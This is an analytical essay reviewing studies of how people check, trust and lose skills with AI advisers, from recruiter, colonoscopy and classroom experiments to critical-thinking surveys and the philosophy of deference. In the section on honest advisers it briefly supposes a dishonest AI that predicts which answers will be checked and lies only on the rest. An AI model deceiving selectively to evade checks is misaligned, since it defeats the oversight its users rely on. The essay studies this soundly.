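Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* builds a formal model of this trade-off and tests it on professional recruiters. In the model, a worker sees an AI's recommendation and decides whether a job candidate is good enough. She can follow the recommendation or spend effort C finding out the truth. She makes the effort only if the recommendation leaves her in enough doubt, meaning that the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. This matches the checking rule above for someone who catches every error.

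In Dell'Acqua's model, a worker with a more accurate AI is in doubt less often, so she makes less effort. Her decisions are all correct when the AI is useless, because she always does the work, and when the AI is perfect. Between these extremes, some of her decisions are wrong, and a more accurate AI can make them worse. Dell'Acqua acknowledged that the result is less symmetrical if effort does not guarantee a correct decision. The worker skips the effort only when it would burden her more than the errors it would prevent, so she is not being careless. An employer who cares about accuracy and does not bear the burden of her effort may still prefer a worse AI.

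He hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, one that was right about 75 percent of the time, or no AI. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, four without AI and eight with it. The table covers the other 32, which were judged without feedback, and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures for the AI groups are his estimated effects added to the average for recruiters without AI.

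| AI | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The paper's main finding is that recruiters with the 75 percent accurate AI outperformed those with the 85 percent accurate AI. The gap in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The evidence was borderline on a measure that also counted recruiters' confidence (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls). There was much clearer evidence that recruiters with the less accurate AI spent more time (p < 0.01), although they did not open significantly more sections of each application.

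Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so there is little sign that the better AI made them less attentive. The worse AI seems to have made people work harder than they would have alone, perhaps because they were weighing a doubtful recommendation as well as the application. This matters for the acceleration argument because the result suggests that people with a worse adviser would check more, but does not show that a good adviser makes people pay less attention than they did before they had one.

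Retellings have made the result sound stronger. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the findings "clear and striking" and says recruiters with the worse AI learned its weaknesses and improved. Dell'Acqua's abstract also claims they improved, but their advantage over recruiters without AI was about 3 percentage points in both halves of the main task.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew a different lesson from the same numbers and would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. The better AI alone would have been right 85 percent of the time, and the recruiters who used it were about 11 points less accurate than that. Recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was right in more than 99 percent of cases, but they still overruled it often enough to lose about 15 points. On this task, people checked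 too much or checked badly, and a worse AI would not have solved that.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more hopeful about the time result. He points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as percentages. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", so the wording may have produced the effect. They would have learned little from practice, since over eight applications an AI that is 85 percent accurate makes about one mistake and one that is 75 percent accurate makes two.

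### People checking language models

Surveys suggest that many people do not check the output of language models. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites an EY survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. In another survey, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66 percent of employees trusted AI output without checking it, and more than half reported mistakes at work caused by relying on it too much.

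These mistakes show that trust leads to some losses, but not that the losses outweighed the effort checking would have taken. The surveys also can't show that people stopped checking because errors became rare, since some may never have checked. The same paper finds that decisions to verify seem to depend on how relevant the answer is and what could go wrong, which is what we would expect if people roughly weigh the possible loss against the effort of checking.

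People should check more when checking takes less effort, because it is then worthwhile even at lower error rates. But an easier check may also catch fewer errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several kinds of supporting material for people judging whether an AI's answers were true. Retrieved passages and explanations written by a language model both made people more efficient without reducing their overall accuracy. But on more complex answers, such as lists and summaries, people were somewhat less accurate with either aid than when they worked from the PDF.

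The researchers suggest that people who had the written explanations may have accepted more of the answers, concluded that the AI was accurate, and so trusted it more. They warn that this could become a cycle in which trust makes people evaluate answers less critically. If so, people who judge an adviser by their own past checks could overrate it, because they count every error they miss as a correct answer.

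### What honesty changes

An honest and well-calibrated adviser can tell people which answers to check. Suppose the adviser that is wrong 1 percent of the time marks five answers in every hundred as doubtful, and correctly says each has a 16 percent chance of being wrong. Those five answers then contain four fifths of all its errors. If the treasurer checks only the doubtful answers, her average cost is 0.61 per answer, compared with 1 if she checks nothing and 5.2 if she checks everything. Checking the doubtful answers is therefore worthwhile, even though the adviser is no more accurate.

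The warnings don't cover errors the adviser is unaware of. If it misreads the bond contract without noticing, it can honestly report the wrong reading with no warning. A treasurer who has learned to check only the doubtful answers will then skip the one that could ruin the town. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* provides some evidence for this risk, since people searched less when a display marked which of the AI's claims were uncertain.

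Calibration might still help if the adviser gives a number. If a calibrated adviser says "I am 99.9 percent sure," the risk of error is one in 1,000. Someone who knows that an error would cost 100,000 can then work out that the expected loss is 100, so a check costing 5 is worth it. Someone who hears only that the adviser is nearly certain will probably skip the check.

Honesty also makes occasional checks more informative. An honest adviser's errors are accidents, so the answers the treasurer checks are a reasonable guide to similar ones she doesn't. If a dishonest adviser could predict which answers she would check, it could lie only on the others, and she would not catch the lies.

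These calculations leave out the value of the practice she gets from checking. With an adviser that is wrong 1 percent of the time, checking every answer comes out 4.2 worse per answer than checking none, so it would be worthwhile only if the practice were worth more than that to her or to the town.

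## What happens to skills when AI does the work

The third step of the acceleration argument is that people lose skills, or never acquire them, when AI does their work. In most tests of how people later perform without AI, those who had been getting answers from it did worse than those who had worked alone. But the tests usually came soon after the AI use, and many of the participants were learners. The evidence that AI can get in the way of learning is better than the evidence that it destroys skills people already have.

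People can perform poorly without AI for different reasons. Suppose the treasurer's AI adviser goes offline for a week. The treasurer may have forgotten how to forecast tax receipts, which she once did well. Her deputy, who joined after the town bought the adviser, may never have learned. Their accountant may know how, but give up on the spreadsheet after ten minutes because working by hand now feels slow. The treasurer needs a refresher and the deputy needs teaching, while the accountant may only need a few days to get used to the work again.

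### Experienced workers after automation arrives

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced ENDO-AID, an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination, in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

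Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The study had no comparison group of centres that never had AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have rushed. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which might have shown whether they did.

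The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, no better than before they had AI, although Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. They suggest that those trials may have overstated the benefit, because the doctors working without AI had already become worse through using it on other days. But detection would also have fallen, both with and without AI, if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

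The fall was largest at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and still worked without AI on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, the problem was closer to complacency than to deskilling, and it might take less time to fix than a lost skill would take to relearn.

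*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a case that looks more like forgetting. In 2018, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is close to the treasurer's situation, although the system did not use AI. One group of accountants can't show how common such forgetting is, but it suggests the doctors' three months may have been too short to reveal it.

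### Learners who never acquire the skill

Experiments with learners are easier to interpret because researchers can randomly assign who gets the AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots built on GPT-4. GPT Base gave students whatever help they asked for. GPT Tutor had safeguards and gave hints, so students still had to work on the problems themselves. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the students were at a high school in Turkey and used the chatbots in class to review mathematics they had already covered.

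*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students across three grades. Students who had practised with a chatbot called GPT Base did 17 percent worse once it was taken away than students who had never had a chatbot. The safeguards in a second chatbot, GPT Tutor, largely prevented this loss.

Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, which was right only 51 percent of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The experiment is a poor guide to the effects of truthful AI, because some students may have done badly after copying faulty methods. But it also counts against the idea that an adviser's mistakes keep people sharp, since GPT Base's users learned less than students without AI despite its errors.

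Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied learning at work by recruiting 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could solve both tasks fully and correctly. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

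The programmers who had used AI scored about 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who hadn't (p = 0.010). They didn't finish significantly faster either, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own.

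This small experiment tested what people learned in an hour, with a quiz straight afterwards. The programmers also had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it at work the next day. The experiment shows that people can produce working code without learning much about it, but not whether they would catch up over several months of using the library.

A failure to learn is also harder to notice than a lost skill, because the person has no earlier performance to fall short of. If the town judged the treasurer's deputy by the budgets he produced with the adviser, he would look as capable as the treasurer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing data are poorly suited to detecting a failure to learn. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but show how they apply the abilities they have, rather than what they are learning. Controlled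 studies can measure learning, but not on that scale. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across society.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people also become less willing to try. In three online experiments, some participants solved a series of problems with GPT-5 available. The researchers had given it the correct solution to each problem, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get the solution immediately. They then removed the AI without warning, and participants had to solve three more problems alone. Control participants did all the same problems without AI.

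Participants could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers and there was no penalty for a wrong one, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
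| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in every experiment. It also skipped significantly more problems in the first and third experiments. In the second experiment, which was the largest, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 control participants and only 6 of the 191 with AI. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions beforehand and excluded people based on the results. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points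 to 6.

Giving up explains only part of that smaller gap. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79 percent of the problems they attempted, and the control group about 83 percent. Control participants had just worked through 11 fraction problems by themselves, and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. That extra practice may explain the difference, since people are unlikely to forget how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour.

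Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. If so, each use of AI would make the next more tempting, which would support the acceleration argument. But they did not test this explanation, and they measured persistence only immediately after people lost access to the AI. Their participants also had little reason to struggle with a hard fraction problem, since they were paid a fixed amount for an online study. The treasurer has more reason to persist because her council expects a budget.

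Online experiments like these also depend on people following instructions. When Shen and Tamkin ran early versions of their study on one recruitment platform, 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after a clearer warning. They moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their control participants not to use AI. If some used it while practising, the true effect of AI could be larger than measured.

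### A month with an accurate AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* is the closest test of truthful AI. Participants discussed news items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the truth. Each item was a headline with an image, either real or generated by AI. The researchers first tested the chatbot, GPT-4o with web search, on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong.

Participants completed three sessions over four weeks. In each one, they judged four items alone, discussed the same items with the chatbot and judged them again, then judged four new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 finished and passed the attention checks.

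While people had the chatbot, their accuracy rose by an average of 21 points after the discussions. They responded as people should to an adviser that knows the truth, changing their minds in 81 percent of conversations when they were wrong at first and almost always keeping their answer when they were right.

Participants did not learn to spot fakes themselves. Their accuracy on new items judged straight after using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first (p < 0.001), almost entirely because they recognised fewer of the fakes. On items they judged before using the chatbot, accuracy was 6.8 points lower in the last session, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

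The judgments made before each session measure lasting skill better, because people had by then gone two weeks without the chatbot. They show no improvement and no clear decline. The larger fall straight after using the chatbot may reflect tiredness, or a temporary habit of waiting for it to point out what was wrong. The conclusion in the paper's abstract, that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities", goes further than these results support. The study also had no group that judged news for a month without AI, so some of the decline could come from boredom with the task.

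Participants' own impressions were a poor guide to what they had learned. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as sceptical of the chatbot at first but more confident in it later. One of them said in the first week that the chatbot had taught them nothing, and in the last week that it had taught them to compare sources. Yet the group as a whole was no better at judging news without the chatbot. Someone in the treasurer's position could likewise feel well informed about municipal finance after three years of clear, accurate explanations, and find out how much she had learned only when she had to work without them.

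### Asking for answers and asking for help

Several of these studies suggest that the effect on skill depends heavily on what people ask the AI to do. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. Those participants later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group.

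Shen and Tamkin found a similar division when they watched recordings of the programmers at work. Those who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged between 24 and 39 percent on the quiz, depending on how they used it. Those who asked conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged between 65 and 86 percent. Each pattern of use included only two to seven people, so the exact averages are unreliable.

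These people chose how to use the AI, so the differences may come from the people themselves. In Liu and colleagues' data, participants who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent in the control group, although both groups had worked without it. The non-users were probably better at fractions or more interested in them to begin with. The high-school experiment is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers assigned students to GPT Tutor or GPT Base.

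*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions were associated with better detection of fakes afterwards (r = 0.29, p = 0.047) and slightly worse detection during the conversation, though the second result was not significant. The paper examined about 20 conversational strategies this way, so at least one could easily have passed the usual significance threshold by chance. But such a trade-off would make sense, since a question leaves people to work out what an answer would have told them.

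A very capable AI could therefore make people more skilled. A Go player can finish a game unaided, then review it with a program that plays better than any human, comparing each move with the one the program would have made. In her first year, the treasurer likewise made her own forecasts and compared them with the adviser's. A truthful adviser is better for this than an unreliable one, because a learner who compares her work with wrong answers will pick up mistakes.

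None of these experiments compared a more truthful AI with a less truthful one and then tested people without it, so only a rough comparison between studies is possible. The AI in Liu and colleagues' study had the correct solutions, while GPT Base was wrong about half the time. People did worse afterwards in both cases. The studies differ in too many ways to show which kind of AI does more harm, but they provide no evidence that an inaccurate AI protects people's skills.

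Shen and Tamkin's explanation offers some support for the acceleration argument. If programmers learn by fixing errors, an AI that always supplies working code will deprive them of practice, while a worse one would leave them errors to fix. But they would benefit only if they fixed the errors themselves, and the programmers who repeatedly asked the AI to find and correct their errors had the lowest scores in the study. Similarly, with a less truthful adviser, the treasurer might investigate a suspicious forecast herself, or she might ask the adviser to try again.

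### Which skills people need to judge advice

Losing a skill matters less if people can still tell when the AI has made a mistake. Shen and Tamkin divided programming ability into four parts with this in mind. To supervise an AI that writes code, people need to read code, find errors in it and understand the ideas behind it. Remembering the exact way to write each command matters less, and they left it out of the quiz because an AI query or a web search can easily correct such mistakes. The widest gap was in finding errors, the ability a supervisor would use most directly, but they had not planned that analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation.

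Losing a skill probably does little harm if mistakes in that kind of work are obvious or people have another reliable way to detect them. An adult who can't do long division can check an answer on a second calculator. But when a doctor relies on AI to mark adenomas and it misses one, no mark appears on the screen, so she will find the growth only if she is still looking and can recognise it.

Skills can also matter because other skills depend on them. Liu and colleagues argue that children need fractions to learn algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers behind the high-school experiment, similarly argues in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* that students who lean on AI may not build the skills they need to use it well later. An adult who already understands fractions risks much less by no longer calculating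 them by hand.

The spreadsheet formulas may not matter much to the treasurer, but she does need to know that tax receipts should fall after the town's largest employer closes, and which clauses in a bond contract could be ruinous. She may have learned both by building forecasts and reading contracts. If so, she can't hand over all of that routine work and expect to keep her judgment, and the next treasurer may never develop it.

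As she loses these skills, she checks more slowly and misses more errors, so checking is worthwhile only if the adviser is wrong more often. In the earlier example, where an error costs the town 100, her break-even error rate was 6.25 percent. If a check now costs her 10 instead of 5 and catches 40 percent of errors instead of 80, that rate rises to 10 / (0.4 × 100), or 25 percent. It would then no longer be worthwhile for her to check an adviser that is wrong 20 percent of the time.

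The bond contract is still worth reading, but reading it now lowers the average cost, including her effort, from 100 to only 70, when it used to lower it to 25. The adviser is no less accurate than before, but the town has lost more than half of the protection her checks used to provide.

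## Critical thinking among people who use generative AI

Someone who could spot an AI's mistake may not be looking for one, so how much people think while using AI is a separate question from what they can do without it. In surveys, people who are more confident in AI report thinking less critically when they use it, and in experiments they often adopt its wrong answers. These studies do not show that people think less because AI has earned their trust by being truthful. They may also think less because asking an AI is easier than working something out, and people who dislike mental effort may be the most eager to ask.

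### Offloading, from shopping lists to chatbots

Cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to a tool, is common and often harmless. Someone who writes a shopping list doesn't have to remember what to buy, but still decides what goes on the list and may notice at the shop that it leaves out bread. A driver using satellite navigation doesn't have to work out the route, but still chooses the destination and can see when a road is closed. Both still do other mental work that helps them notice mistakes.

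Offloading can still affect what people remember. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) cites the "Google effect", in which people became less likely to remember information they expected to find online. But according to *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), the evidence that AI and search tools harm people's general ability to learn and remember is largely inconclusive.

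Generative AI can supply both an answer and the reasons for it, so it can take over more of the reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, therefore distinguish offloading, in which people use the tool to help them reason, from "cognitive surrender", in which they adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. A treasurer offloads when she asks an AI adviser to calculate the interest on three bond offers and then weighs the offers herself. She surrenders if she accepts the AI's choice of bond without thinking it through. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better at the task than the person.

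Surrender is a thoughtless kind of deference. If the treasurer had considered the adviser's record and decided to trust its advice on bonds, she would be deferring without surrendering. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) adds that offloading becomes a concern when people hand over their reasoning before forming their own view.

### What the studies measure

Researchers do not agree on what critical thinking is. Lee and colleagues used Bloom's taxonomy, a classification from education research that lists six mental activities: recalling facts, understanding them, applying them to a new problem, breaking a problem into parts, combining ideas, and evaluating the result. Choudhuri and colleagues defined critical thinking as a willingness to consider other views and a habit of questioning evidence. They separately measured two related habits, reflection (monitoring one's own understanding) and the need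 to know why an answer is right.

*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly used general tests designed before generative AI, which miss the difficulty of judging answers that are fluent but wrong. A claim that AI users "think less critically" may therefore mean only that they reported less effort on a task or described themselves as less reflective. Shaw and Nave instead measured whether people solved puzzles correctly.

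### Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself

Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three real tasks, giving 936 usable examples. For each task, participants reported whether they had thought critically and whether the AI had changed the effort required for each of Bloom's six activities. They reported thinking critically in 59 percent of the examples.

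Participants also rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. The odds that they reported critical thinking halved with each extra point of confidence that the AI could do the task (p < 0.001), and rose by about 30 percent with each extra point of confidence that they could do it themselves (p = 0.026). Confidence in evaluating the AI's output had a similar positive association (p = 0.046). For someone with a 60 percent chance of reporting critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI corresponds to a chance of about 43 percent, and one more point of self-confidence to about 66 percent.

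If these associations are causal, the treasurer's three years with a truthful adviser would discourage critical thinking in two ways. Its accurate forecasts have made her more confident in it, and lack of practice has probably made her less confident in herself.

However, people's general trust in AI made no detectable difference to whether they reported thinking critically. How good they thought the AI was at the particular task did make a difference, which suggests that they were adjusting to the task. Their written comments support this: 116 participants described thinking critically to avoid bad consequences, including a pharmacist who feared suspension if she submitted a faulty document, while 55 said they had not because the task was trivial. Microsoft Research similarly concludes from the survey that people review AI output less critically when they think little is at stake. This roughly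 follows the rule for worthwhile checking. But Lee and colleagues worry that people who think critically only when the stakes are high will be out of practice when they need to.

### Frequent users

Other studies compare people who use AI a lot with people who use it less. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed and interviewed 666 people. Dolan (2025), summarizing the study in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*, reports that more frequent AI users showed weaker critical thinking, largely because they offloaded more of their thinking, and that the pattern was strongest among younger people. The journal corrected Gerlich's paper in September 2025, after Dolan's summary appeared. Even if the correlation is sound, it can't show that AI use weakened anyone's thinking.

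Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more also used it more in their coursework (a standardised coefficient of 0.64). A student whose use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand. Some confidence intervals in the paper's tables do not contain their own estimates, so the exact figures need checking.

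In the researchers' model, trust was linked to lower engagement entirely because trusting students used AI more. This differs from the second step of the acceleration argument, in which people who trust an adviser check a smaller share of its answers. The researchers also suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which routine use weakens students' thinking habits, which makes them rely on AI more. But they surveyed each student only once, so they could not observe a cycle.

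Students who were confident with computers used AI more and reported less engagement. Lee and colleagues found that self-confidence goes with more critical thinking, but their participants rated their confidence in doing the task without AI. Both findings can hold, because someone can be comfortable with AI and know little about the task.

The forum survey of employees mentioned earlier, which linked daily AI use to signs of dependence, is best treated as exploratory. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as a "brief" review of the AI's output, and a brief review is enough for some tasks.

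### Brain recordings

*Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) describes a small, widely reported MIT Media Lab study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025). The researchers recorded participants' electrical brain activity as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker signs of brain activity associated with mental control, forming memories and creativity. Choudhuri and colleagues note that the ChatGPT users also remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it.

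The recordings usefully add to self-reports, but they do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone's brain. We would expect brain activity to be lower when people hand over part of a task, and it would probably also be lower in someone who used a calculator for long division. People will also remember fewer sentences from an essay if they did not compose them. Only later tests without AI, like those described earlier, could reveal lasting harm.

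### Adopting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

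The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved in the first and third experiments, which had 359 and 450 participants. The columns for people with AI include puzzles where they chose not to consult it.

| Experiment | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 3, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

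In the first experiment, people consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. People with access to the AI were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Confidence rose similarly in the "I don't know" experiments.

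The 80 percent figure overstates how often people surrendered. The AI's wrong answer was the one people already found tempting, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed the AI would probably have given the same answer alone. A better measure is the fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent. If the people who consulted the AI would otherwise have done as well as the group without it, its wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they consulted it, which is still a large effect.

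In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent among other participants. Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduce surrender. But these participants also solved far more puzzles without AI, so they were better able to recognise a wrong answer. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 points compared with having no AI, and lowered the other participants' accuracy by about 12. Rewards and feedback made people more accurate overall, but it is less clear that they reduced the harm from the AI's errors.

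"Surrender" also describes how people think, which their answers only partly reveal. Someone who accepts the AI's answer may have read its explanation carefully and found it convincing. The experiments provide good evidence that wrong answers mislead people, but weaker evidence that people stopped thinking.

### Who chooses to use AI

People decide how much to use AI, which makes the surveys hard to interpret. Suppose 100 people who enjoy hard thinking each score 70 on a test of critical thinking, and 100 who dislike it each score 50. If 30 of the first group and 70 of the second use AI every day, the daily users will average 56 and everyone else 64, even if AI has affected none of them.

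Some evidence points to this kind of self-selection. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the AI less often (p = 0.019). The second experiment showed a similar tendency, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong advice. However, the researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so some participants may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the AI.

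This problem affects Lee and colleagues' survey less, because each person described several tasks and the statistical model allowed for general differences between people. But the tasks also differed, and people may be confident in AI on tasks that need little thought, so the task itself could explain both their confidence and their lack of effort. The researchers acknowledge that the survey does not establish causation. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a synthesis of a research workshop, treats the effect of AI output on critical thinking as a question for further experiments.

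Self-reports may also reflect a change in the type of thinking people do. Lee and colleagues found that workers put less effort into gathering information and solving problems, and more into verifying information and fitting the AI's answer to their needs. One nurse, for example, had ChatGPT write a leaflet for diabetic patients, then checked it against her hospital's guidelines. Someone who reads an AI's draft closely and changes nothing may also have thought critically, although the finished document won't show it.

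This shift from producing answers to checking them probably explains only part of the reported fall in effort, because participants often reported putting less effort into evaluation too. They reported less effort for 55 percent of the tasks where they rated it, and more for only 16 percent. For recalling facts, they reported less effort for 72 percent and more for 4 percent. But participants sometimes confused finding the whole task easier with needing less effort to think critically, especially when they were satisfied with the AI's answer.

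### Separating earned trust from convenience

The acceleration argument requires that people think less because the AI has proved truthful. Lee and colleagues' participants gave that reason and others. Eighty-three mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, and one of them explained that ChatGPT usually gives good answers to simple factual questions. Another 44 mentioned lack of time. One was a sales representative with a daily quota, who had little time to consider what the AI had written and might have accepted a worse AI's output just as quickly.

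To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign people to one of two AIs that differ in accuracy but are equally fast, fluent and easy to use. People would need to find out how accurate their AI was, which could take many questions if the difference were small. Then both groups should receive the same answers, some wrong, as in the last conversation in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Any difference in how hard the groups thought would then come from their earlier experience.

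A third group should use the more accurate AI without learning whether its answers were right. If this group thought as little as the people who had seen the AI's good record, the likelier explanation would be convenience or existing trust. If they thought more, that would suggest that earned trust reduces effort. The researchers should record behaviour, such as which sources people open and whether they work out an answer before asking, because self-reports can miss effort that has moved from producing answers to checking them. They should also measure people's trust before they start using the AI.

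Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters comes closest to this design. Recruiters spent longer on each application when their AI was 75 percent accurate than when it was 85 percent accurate. Convenience is unlikely to explain the difference, because both AIs were equally easy to follow. But Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their AI was, so they did not have to learn it from experience. They may also have spent longer because the less accurate AI added to their work.

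Shaw and Nave's second experiment is weak evidence against convenience as the main cause of people's reliance on AI. They expected people to rely on the AI more when each puzzle had a 30-second limit, but people consulted it on 50 percent of the puzzles with the limit and 54 percent without it. The evidence is weak because typing a question and reading the reply also takes time.

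## When deferring to a reliable source is rational, and what it costs

If an AI is right more often than the person using it, adopting its answer without working it out herself may be her best way of reaching the truth. Philosophers have argued for decades about when it is rational to defer to experts, and their arguments mostly support deferring to a more reliable source on questions of fact. But deference stays rational only while somebody can tell whether the source is still reliable, and widespread deference can leave fewer people able to tell.

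### Why people have to defer

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) pointed out that he believed countless things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because its carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He did have reason to think that somebody else had the evidence. The treasurer is in this position when the town's auditor tells her that a new accounting rule applies to the pension fund. She has not studied the rule, but she has good reason to believe that the auditor has.

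Hardwig considered such beliefs rational. If they were not, he argued, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person can master only a small part of what the society knows. Experts also rely on one another. Hardwig described a physics experiment whose report listed 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the report.

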